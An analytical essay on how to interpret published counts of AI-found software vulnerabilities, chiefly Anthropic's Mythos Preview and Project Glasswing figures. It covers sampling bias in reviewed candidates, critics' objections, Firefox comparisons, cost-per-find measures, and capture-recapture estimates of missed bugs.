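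Anthropic's choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether its models describe real bugs. It is also practical because the outside firms judge the reports before the maintainers see them, and only the maintainers can say what they will fix. But duplicates are becoming a larger problem. Stenberg says curl now gets detailed duplicates because more than one person runs the same tools. A second report of a known flaw is as accurate as the first, but it gives the maintainer more to read and usually nothing new to fix.

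Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, but warns that patches take a long time to appear. A patch shows that a maintainer thought the flaw worth fixing, but counting patches can't replace counting rejections, because a report without a patch may be wrong, or it may be correct but not yet read by an overworked volunteer.

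## Check totals projected from a reviewed sample: Anthropic's published counts

When an AI system produces candidate vulnerabilities faster than people can review them, the publisher may use the reviews completed so far to estimate how many of the rest are real. The accuracy of that estimate depends mostly on how the publisher chose which candidates to review. Anthropic's search of open-source software is a useful example because the company has published counts for most stages since April 2026, so readers can check its early claims against later figures.

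### April: "thousands" of flaws and 198 reviews

In their launch post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the ones they described. The model assigned the severity ratings. To show that the ratings were reliable, the researchers reported that outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors chose the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if contractors agreed with the model equally often on the other findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

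A sample of 198 reports can be large enough to support a claim as loose as "thousands", although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim rested on "just 198 manual reviews". If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, 89% agreement in the sample would put the rate for all the reports between about 84% and 93%, at 95% confidence, whether there were 2,000 reports or 20,000.

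The choice of reports is a bigger problem. Carlini and colleagues had another copy of the model discard false or unimportant candidates, then sent the most severe of the rest to the contractors. The 89% also measures only agreement about severity. The post omits the number of false alarms among the 198 reports, which is why Schneier and Lie called the result "impressive, but incomplete". It also omits the total number of candidates, so readers could not repeat the calculation behind "thousands".

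### When a sample can stand for the rest

If reviewers pick candidates at random, the share of real vulnerabilities in the sample will usually be close to the share among all candidates, and the likely error depends mainly on the sample's size. If they review the most severe candidates first, they can't assume the two shares will be close.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 candidates and rates 2,000 of them serious and 8,000 minor. Of these, 90% of the serious candidates and 40% of the minor ones are real flaws. Reviewers check 1,900 serious candidates and 100 minor ones, and confirm 1,750 of the 2,000 they checked, or 87.5%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 candidates gives 8,750 real flaws, but there are only 5,000.

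The publisher could correct most of this error by reporting the results for each severity level separately. A reader could then get the right total by applying 90% to the 2,000 serious candidates and 40% to the 8,000 minor ones. The correction fails if the reviewers also chose selectively within a level, for example by starting with minor candidates that came with a reproducible crash.

The bias can also make the projection too low. A model that exaggerates may give its most dramatic mistakes the highest severity ratings, and the severe candidates would then contain a larger share of false alarms than the rest. If a publisher reviewed severe candidates first, readers therefore have reason to distrust the projection, but they can't tell from this alone whether it is too high or too low.

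### May: the projection of "nearly 3,900"

On May 22 Anthropic published much fuller figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme through which it gives selected organisations access to its models to secure important software. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidates. The model rated 6,202 of these high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202, with these results:

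| | Number | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates and concluded that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in open-source code. The exact product is 3,873.

The May results were worse than April's. If all 198 reports in April were rated high or critical, at least 89% of them kept a serious rating, because an exact match leaves the rating unchanged. In May only 62.4% did, or 69% excluding false alarms. At a rate of 89%, the projection would have been about 5,500. "Thousands" still fairly described the lower projection, but reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 serious flaws by late May.

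The May projection is sounder than April's in one important way. It covers only candidates that the model rated high or critical, and the sample comes from the same group, so reviewing serious candidates before minor ones does not distort it. Its accuracy still depends on how the reviewers chose 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates. If they chose at random, the margin of error is about 120 vulnerabilities either way. If they began with critical candidates, or with those that had a working exploit, the remaining 4,450 could be quite different from the ones they reviewed. Without any assumption about those 4,450, the number of serious vulnerabilities could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

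Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports the totals for candidates of all severities from Anthropic's dashboard on the same day. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The article cites a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample and that the 90.8% rate might hold only for the best candidates.

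Subtracting the serious candidates from these totals leaves 16,817 others. Reviewers had checked only about 148 of those, less than 1%, compared with 28% of the serious candidates, so Echo was right about the selection. But about 139 of the 148 were real, or 94%, so there is no sign that the model was less accurate about minor flaws. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and Anthropic did not say why reviewers chose those candidates.

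Some press coverage used the wrong denominators. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* describes more than 10,000 critical flaws across 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 patched. Anthropic's count of 10,000 also included high-severity flaws, and it credited most of them to about 50 partner organisations searching their own software. The 1,000 projects and 97 patches come from Anthropic's separate open-source scan. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports from that scan to 281 projects, so maintainers had patched about 6% of what they received, not the 1% implied by the article's figures. Help Net Security mistook the 281 projects that received reports for the number scanned, which raises the average from at most 23 candidates per project to 82.

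### November: what the counts alone establish

Anthropic has since updated the dashboard several times. The August figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic. The last row shows the lowest and highest share of candidates that could be real, with no assumptions about the unreviewed ones.

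| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed share of reviewed | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Possible share of all candidates | 7.5%–99.2% | 17.5%–98.3% | 15.8%–99.0% |

The November total consists of 6,009 confirmed candidates, 367 that reviewers rejected, and 31,590 that were unreviewed. The share that is real could therefore be anywhere from 15.8%, if all the unreviewed candidates are false, to 99.0%, if they are all real.

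Neither extreme is plausible. A system that was right about 94% of the reviewed candidates is very unlikely to be wrong about all the others. But any narrower range depends on an assumption about candidates that no outside reviewer has checked. If half of those unreviewed candidates were real, 57% of all candidates would be real. The lower limit fell between August and November because Anthropic's models added 11,813 candidates while reviewers checked 1,368 more.

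Better candidates alone don't explain the rise in the confirmed share from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between August and November, confirmed findings grew by 1,433, which is 65 more than the number of new reviews. Even if every new review had confirmed a flaw, Anthropic must also have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some rejected candidates from the count. There may be a good reason, such as a reviewer reproducing a bug on the second attempt.

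The two sets of figures also cover different systems. The May total came from Mythos Preview, while the November total includes candidates from other Claude models, going back to November 2025. The 94.2% therefore does not measure any one model.

### What a few hundred random reviews would add

Anthropic could narrow the range cheaply by drawing a random sample from the unreviewed candidates and publishing every verdict. Suppose reviewers confirmed 80% of such a sample. Adding the 6,009 findings already confirmed would give these ranges at 95% confidence:

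| Random reviews | Real candidates out of 37,966 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,009–37,599 | 15.8%–99.0% |
| 100 | about 28,500–33,400 | 75%–88% |
| 400 | about 30,000–32,400 | 79%–85% |
| 1,000 | about 30,500–32,000 | 80%–84% |

The first hundred reviews would shrink the range from 83 percentage points to about 13, whereas going from 400 to 1,000 would remove only about two points. The 6,376 reviews Anthropic already has can't narrow the range nearly as much without an assumption about the unreviewed findings, because reviewers didn't pick findings at random.

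Reviewing a random sample would mainly delay work on severe bugs, because reviewers would spend some of their time on minor ones. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Between late August and early November the firms reviewed about 20 candidates a day, so 400 random reviews would take them roughly three weeks and 100 would take five days. The delay would be a little shorter than that, because the sample would include some severe candidates that the firms would have reviewed anyway.

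Anthropic has published another sample, which also may not be random. Penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, across 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. By the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 would be true positives, a rate of 99%. For a maintainer who wants only new problems, the rate would be 88%, and with a sample of 97 the true figure could be from about 80% to 93%.

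This sample strengthens the case that most of the serious candidates are real. It does not test the less severe ones, which made up nearly three quarters of the total in May.

### Reported, acknowledged and patched

According to the dashboard, Anthropic had "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open source projects" by November 2. "Disclosed" means that Anthropic had told the maintainers, not the public. "Vulnerabilities" is too strong a word, because 3,225 of the reports (63%) went directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them, and according to the dashboard's chart, these may contain false positives. The counts alone show that between 1,862 and 5,087 of the reports were real.

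Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,635 are listed as "acknowledged by maintainer". This means only that the maintainer responded, so a reply rejecting the report would count too.

Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%. In May Anthropic wrote that it was probably undercounting patches, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to scan for the fix. Direct reports can also lead to patches, so dividing 629 by the 1,862 reports that outside firms had checked would not give a valid patch rate.

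These were still the latest totals at the end of November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) quoted them. On November 16, Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was giving maintainers another 30 days to deal with overdue high- and critical-severity reports before it published them. Outsiders will then be able to examine many more findings, but these will also be a selected group, because they are all severe and the new timelines exclude findings that no person has reviewed.

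### VulnCheck's criticisms

Since April, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has compared Anthropic's claims with its records. His main source is the dashboard's ledger, a list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Until its publication deadline, an entry shows little more than its status, its severity ratings and a code that lets readers check the details later.

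In September, Garrity pointed out that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). He said this made him question Anthropic's true positive rate, which was then 91.4%.

On its dashboard, Anthropic counts an entry as withdrawn if the company retracted the finding, if the finding duplicated a known issue, or if someone edited the details, which creates a new entry and retires the old one. Only a retraction suggests a false alarm. The number of fixes is also a poor test of accuracy, because it depends on how quickly maintainers work.

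By November the ledger had 419 withdrawn entries. If, in the worst case, an outside firm had wrongly confirmed all of them, the share of reviewed findings that were real would fall from 94.2% to 87.7%. Garrity's doubt remains reasonable in a weaker form, because Anthropic does not publish how many withdrawals were retractions and how many were edits.

His second criticism was that the totals did not match. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings and 462 advisories, while the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's earlier post from June, reported a gap between 88 advisories and 27 fixed entries.

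The lists count different things, which explains part of this. Anthropic lists an advisory only after the deadline for publication has passed and the issuing authority has published it. Also, at least four findings in the November list have two CVEs each, so the numbers of CVEs and findings would differ even if both were correct.

The gap in fixes is harder to explain. Garrity could link the 202 fixed entries to 113 named projects, and the ledger names a project only after the deadline has passed, normally 45 days after a patch. If the ledger marks entries as fixed only then, it will always lag behind the dashboard. But the 421 patches the dashboard counted in August should have passed 45 days by about October 10. On November 2, the ledger marked only 217 entries as fixed, while the dashboard's count had risen to 629. Anthropic may have reclassified some entries as duplicates or given some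 maintainers longer, but the criticism still holds because its definitions don't account for a gap that large.

At least one total agrees closely. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks the November ledger into 4,866 reported entries, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn include the direct reports that no outside firm had checked, so Poireault is wrong to describe all 5,276 as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities".

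Garrity's third criticism, that the model overrates severity, is the best supported. Among findings in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security describes a similar pattern in 27 findings that had CVEs by May. The model's ratings differed from those of maintainers and independent scorers in 14 cases and were higher in 13 of them. Only one of its eight critical ratings stayed critical. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical because an attacker could control workflows in other parts of the system. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

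The dashboard's definitions don't address this criticism, and Anthropic's own figures from May support it. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers rated about 56 findings high or critical for every 100 that Claude did. At that ratio, the roughly 5,600 real flaws among the 6,202 candidates would include about 3,150 serious ones, rather than the projected total of nearly 3,900. This estimate is rough because maintainers' ratings are usually available only for flaws with published advisories, and those flaws may not be typical.

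Garrity also complained that the ledger omits the scoring details behind each rating, such as whether an attacker needs a password. With those details, a reader could tell whether the model had analyzed a flaw incorrectly or just used a harsher scale than the maintainer.

### Duplicates and the November correction

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity noted that duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months (the post gives both 1,654 and 1,670). He took this as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them.

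The dashboard defines duplicates differently, as entries that describe the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry would count as withdrawn if someone outside Anthropic already knew of the bug. EconoTimes adds that the August ledger had labelled its two entries "merged", so the figures for the two dates aren't directly comparable.

Garrity has better evidence for his warning. In September he identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also gave a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason for shortening its deadlines in November.

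Anthropic's earlier totals also counted some bugs more than once. In the November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for reports sent to maintainers, reports sent directly and reports acknowledged. It explained that many of the reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some withdrawn ones.

The correction was large. In early October, Anthropic put the number of unverified reports sent directly to maintainers at nearly 5,000, but on November 2 the dashboard showed 3,225. The difference is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, so most of the duplicates were probably direct reports. If so, about a third of these unverified reports described a bug that was also in another Anthropic report.

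Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its totals smaller. But in its note, it does not mention any change to the number of candidates, which it defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. Two distinct crashes can have the same cause, so the 37,966 candidates probably still include duplicates. If they do, multiplying that number by even a perfect estimate of the share that are real would overstate the number of separate flaws. The same applies to the "nearly 3,900" from May, which Anthropic projected before it had identified most of the duplicates. Reviewers could also use a random sample to measure duplication, if they compared each finding they confirmed with all the others.

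VulnCheck's follow-up also cites the curl project as a reason to doubt the 94.2%. Curl's maintainers had by then decided that 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner were not vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's rate counts real bugs of any kind, and Stenberg's final figures for curl give 91% by that measure. Curl's results are a good reason to doubt that most findings are vulnerabilities in the maintainers' sense, but not that most are real bugs.

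Critics can also choose an unhelpful denominator. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixed entries with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the programme look like an almost complete failure. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs. The dashboard's 629 patches out of 5,087 reports are a fairer measure of progress on fixes, though many of the other reports may still be waiting for a maintainer's attention.

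### The denominators still missing

Anthropic has published more about its rejected and unreviewed candidates than most companies that make similar claims, but its figures still don't show how often a scan finds nothing. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by November it had sent reports to 680, but the November dashboard doesn't say how many it had scanned by then. Readers also can't assume that the projects without reports were free of flaws, because some may have candidates that nobody has reviewed, or confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported.

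The published counts also omit the number of runs. A project that Mythos Preview searched once counts the same towards the total as one it searched a thousand times, so readers can't tell how much of the growth from 23,019 to 37,966 candidates came from better models and how much from more searching.

Anthropic has not given the programme's total cost either. If each of the first 1,000 projects had cost as much as the FFmpeg search, model use alone would have cost about $10 million, or $20 million at the upper limit for OpenBSD. Most of the projects are probably smaller and cost less. The six outside firms' fees are extra, and with 6,376 reviews completed, they may be a substantial part of the cost of each confirmed finding.

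## Compare finds per target, per line of code and per dollar

When a publisher does give its targets, runs and costs, readers still have to choose which of them to divide by, and the choice can decide which system looks better. Suppose one company's System C finds 30 vulnerabilities in ten large projects, while another's System D finds 12 in forty small ones:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
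| Vulnerabilities found | 30 | 12 |
| Projects scanned | 10 | 40 |
| Lines of code | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Runs | 600 | 1,200 |
| Spending on model use | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Hours of expert review | 300 | 60 |
| Finds per project | 3 | 0.3 |
| Finds per thousand lines | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Finds per 100 runs | 5 | 1 |
| Finds per $1,000 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Finds per ten hours of review | 1 | 2 |

System C finds more vulnerabilities per project and per run, while System D finds more per line of code, per dollar and per hour. Each company could advertise only the measures that favor its own system without saying anything false.

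### What each unit corrects for

Finds per target corrects for the number of projects searched, but it counts a browser and a small utility equally. System C's projects are on average forty times as large as System D's, so System C's lead in finds per target may come entirely from the size of its projects.

Dividing finds by thousands of lines of code removes the effect of project size, but it treats all lines alike, even though attackers can reach some much more easily than others. Carlini and colleagues explain that when Anthropic's model ranked files for its searches, a file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that parsed raw data from the internet might get a 5. A project with many files that parse such data will probably have more vulnerabilities per line, however good the scanner is.

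Line counts also ignore past auditing, so a scanner will probably find fewer flaws in curl than in neglected code of the same length. Publishers sometimes mention a flaw's age to show that earlier searches missed it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, object that age measures neither severity nor difficulty, and that someone may have known about an old flaw for years without telling anyone.

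The total may include code that nobody searched. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 11 web applications with 1,156,044 lines of Python. The system analysed at most 800 functions in each application, or 1,600 in the largest. A cap like this will tend to lower finds per line in larger applications, because the system examines a smaller share of their code.

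Finds per run corrects for repeated attempts only if the runs are of similar length. System C's runs cost $100 each and System D's cost $5. A company could raise its finds per run just by replacing every two short runs with one long one.

Finds per dollar avoids that problem and is the natural unit for a buyer, but prices differ between models and change over time. Pesoli and colleagues give the price of a million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 for input and $25 for output, five times what the smaller Haiku 4.5 costs. If a company halved its prices, finds per dollar would double without the model finding anything more. Some published costs are also hypothetical. Granberry and colleagues calculated theirs from list prices, although they ran everything on a subscription.

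An hour of expert review is often the scarcest resource, and counting finds per hour penalises a system that produces cheap but unreliable candidates. Pesoli and colleagues include this work in the cost of a finding:

cost per validated finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of validating them) ÷ (number of candidates × share confirmed)

They apply this to the 112 Firefox reports from early 2026, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability, excluding spending on the model. The checking times and hourly rates are their assumptions, since neither Anthropic nor Mozilla has published the hours.

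Review time depends on the reviewer as well as the system. A Firefox engineer with a working test case can confirm a bug much faster than an outsider who has only a description. A publisher can raise its finds per hour by focusing on minor flaws that are quick to confirm, so the figure should be broken down by severity.

### Why later finds cost more

All of these rates also depend on how long the search has already run. The best evidence comes from fuzzing (automated testing with random inputs). For *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

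"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again, but that each additional flaw found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. In its example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

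Böhme and Falk simulated fuzzing on thousands of machines by recording ordinary runs and compressing the timestamps. This assumes that machines can cooperate without any overhead. In practice, overhead would make the cost of finding new flaws rise even faster.

The reason is that easy flaws run out first. If flaw i has a chance pᵢ of turning up in each attempt, the expected number of different flaws after n attempts is:

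S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

This is the earlier formula for repeated runs, added up over all the flaws. Suppose a program has five flaws, which an AI system finds in one run out of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively, and each run costs $10:

| Runs | Total cost | Expected flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 0.8 | about $130 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 1.7 | about $570 |
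| 1,000 | $10,000 | 2.7 | about $3,700 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 3.7 | about $27,000 |

Each extra flaw costs about ten times as much to find as the one before. The same system on the same program looks 200 times as cost-effective after ten runs as after 10,000. A company that stops early will therefore report a lower cost per find than one that searches thoroughly, even if both use the same system.

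Other fuzzing research is consistent with this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which each doubling of the running time let the fuzzers reach about the same amount of additional code.

Language models don't choose inputs at random, so the exact law may not apply to them. IBM's repeated scans of Pillow still showed the same general pattern, with later scans adding fewer new candidates. But a better model can raise the chance of finding a hard flaw from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which sharply lowers the cost per find. Finds per dollar can also jump because a company starts scanning software that nobody has scanned before. A reader who sees only the rate can't distinguish these two causes.

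The difference between old and new flaws also matters for benchmarks. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines could take under a minute to find the known vulnerabilities that one machine found in nearly six hours. Extra computing power therefore greatly speeds up the search for a fixed list of flaws, but a good result on such a list is a poor basis for predicting how many new ones a team would find for the same money.

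### 271 Firefox vulnerabilities against 22

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. The second number is about 12 times the first, but the searches differed in much more than the model.

The details of the first search come from Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, and those of the second mainly from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. For the ratio to measure the models, every row of this table would have to match:

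| What must be equal | Opus 4.6 search | Mythos Preview search |
|---|---|---|
| People running it | Anthropic researchers | Mozilla's own engineers |
| Software around the model | Anthropic's research set-up | Mozilla's system, built on its fuzzing infrastructure |
| Time | Two weeks | No figure published |
| Runs and spending | No figures published | No figures published |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, JavaScript engine first | Selected files and functions, number not published |
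| State of the code | Before the fixes in Firefox 148 | After most of those fixes |
| Judge | Mozilla | Mozilla |
| Counting rule | 22 security bugs, with 90 others counted separately | 271 security bugs, 11 of them low-severity |

Only the judge was clearly the same. Mozilla attributes the improvement mainly to much more capable models and to its engineers' "dramatically improved" techniques for using them.

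The techniques probably account for a good part of the increase. After February, Mozilla built a system that could write and run its own tests, and ran many copies in parallel. It first used this system with Opus 4.6 to look for ways to escape the browser's sandbox, and says that even this model found "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla did not publish the number, which would have been a much better comparison for the 271 than the 22 from Anthropic's search.

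Mozilla's figures for April are a partial substitute. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Its system found roughly 308 of them running Mythos Preview and 37 running other models, a ratio of about eight to one with the same engineers and the same judge. But Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had, and it may have moved nearly all its machines to Mythos Preview as soon as it could.

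Some of the differences put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. The easiest flaws may have been gone, because Mozilla had already fixed the 22 vulnerabilities from the first search and most of the 90 other bugs, which Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts separately. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 in the second total high-severity (66%), compared with 14 of the 22 in the first (64%), so minor bugs did not inflate the second total much.

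The choice of unit can reverse the result. Mozilla gave each of the 22 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6 its own CVE, but grouped the 271 found by Mythos Preview into three "rollup" CVEs, along with 45 bugs from other sources. Counting CVEs would therefore put Opus 4.6 ahead by 22 to three.

Mozilla still found far more vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview than Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6. Even if all 112 of Anthropic's reports had described vulnerabilities, Mozilla would have found more than twice as many. To learn how much of the gain came from the model, Mozilla could run both models on one version of Firefox with the same token limit. It describes swapping models in its system as "trivial", so most of the effort would go into running the searches and reviewing the results.

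### Serious CVEs at 21 organisations

The same difficulty appears on a larger scale in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

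The rise coincided with both the model's release and a large increase in searching. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for its models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had its own programme. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if organisations had spent as much on using them. Researchers can't separate the effects of the model's ability and of spending in these figures, because both increased at the same time in the same organisations.

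Dividing the CVEs by the $100 million would not give a meaningful rate. The price of the search is unclear because the $100 million is the maximum on offer, not the amount used, and Epoch AI points out that partners weren't necessarily paying for their credits. The number of CVEs also depends on how each organisation assigns them, as Mozilla's three rollups show. A useful comparison would need similar organisations that received the same credits for an older model.

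Epoch AI was more confident about exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, and most of them test whether a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models.

Epoch AI suggested that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Fewer false alarms would increase finds per hour of review, even if finds per dollar of model use stayed the same. The claim about severity is harder to accept because maintainers have often lowered Claude's severity ratings, although Epoch AI was comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with maintainers.

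### One run on each of 7,000 entry points

Anthropic came much closer to holding effort constant when it ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a program. The entry points belong to projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing important open-source software. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program's execution. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets.

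Carlini and colleagues give counts for three models, from which one can calculate approximate rates:

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 (3.6%–3.9%) | 595 (8.5%) |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 (0.01%) | "a handful" |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 (0.14%) |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many of the less serious crashes as either older model. If the tier 1 counts for the older models already include their tier 2 crashes, each older model's total is only 150 to 175, and Mythos Preview produced three to four times as many. The gap is wider for full takeovers. Zero successes in 7,000 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.04%, so Mythos Preview's ten full takeovers are very unlikely to be luck.

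This comparison is much more informative than 271 against 22 because every model had the same targets and the same number of attempts. It also includes the failures, which a list of finds would leave out. Even Mythos Preview produced no crash in about 91% of its runs.

Carlini and colleagues give no token counts or costs for the test, so Mythos Preview may have worked longer on each entry point even though the number of runs was equal. The test also counts crashes, not vulnerabilities, so it has the usual limits of a crash oracle. Several entry points in one project could lead to the same faulty code, so the 595 crashes may come from fewer bugs.

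Outsiders can't check any of this because the test is private. Anthropic still uses it, and lists OSS-Fuzz among five cybersecurity evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI quotes crash rates of 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for its successor, Mythos 5, from a later system card. Mythos Preview's rate in April was below 10%, so Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or the scoring. Comparing Mythos 5's 80% with the April figure would suggest a roughly ninefold improvement, but the two models were only about three percentage points apart on the same version of the test.

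Fuzzing researchers had trouble with fair comparisons long before language models. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers and found problems in every one. Its own experiments confirmed that such problems could lead to wrong conclusions about which fuzzer was better.

### Estimating what two tools both missed

None of these rates shows how many flaws are left. If two tools have searched the same code, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

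Suppose the first tool finds n₁ bugs, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same. The first tool has then found a share m/n₂ of the second tool's bugs. If the tools work independently, it should have found about the same share of all N bugs, so n₁/N = m/n₂, which gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A small overlap suggests that many bugs remain, while a nearly complete one suggests that the tools have found most of what they can find.

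Granberry and colleagues published the numbers needed to try this comparison. One of their tools, CrossHair, uses symbolic execution, which treats a function's inputs as unknowns and uses a mathematical solver to look for values that break a stated rule. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules and a simulated database so that CrossHair could run. For comparison, the researchers had the same model search the code without CrossHair. They counted a bug only if a test reproduced it in the real application.

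CrossHair found 221 bugs and the direct search found 1,824. The direct search missed 73 of CrossHair's, so the two had 148 in common. The estimate is therefore:

N = 221 × 1,824 / 148 ≈ 2,724

The two tools found 1,897 different bugs between them, which would leave about 830 that both missed. Chance alone could move the total by about 240 either way.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the tools are independent. If both find the obvious bugs and miss the subtle ones, their finds will overlap more than those of independent tools, and the estimate will be too low. If they specialise in different kinds of bug, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Both effects are plausible here, because the same model wrote CrossHair's rules and did the direct search, but CrossHair mostly found crashes, whereas the direct search mostly found wrong results.

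A third set of finds in the study shows how far off the method can be. While writing rules for CrossHair, the agent flagged 981 bugs, 152 of which CrossHair also found. From these two sets, the formula gives an estimated total of only 1,426 bugs, but the three searches together found 2,136. One likely reason is that the agent's and CrossHair's finds were not independent, since both were parts of the same system and looked at the same functions. The direct search also read whole files, including functions the other two had not examined, and the overlap between two tools can't be used to estimate bugs in code that neither searched.

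Granberry and colleagues' method of counting matches probably also makes the estimates too low. They treated two bugs as the same if they were in the same function, without checking whether they were. If a quarter of the 148 matches were pairs of different bugs, the estimate would rise from 2,724 to about 3,600.

These are also ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. In one, a password of more than 100 characters caused a server error. An AI agent rated 689 of the 1,050 bugs from CrossHair and the rule-writing as low-severity and only 40 as high or critical. No maintainer reviewed the reports. One of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which method had found each bug, and accepted 72% of those from the CrossHair system and 70% of those from the direct search. The total of 2,724 therefore can't be used to estimate how many security flaws these applications contain.

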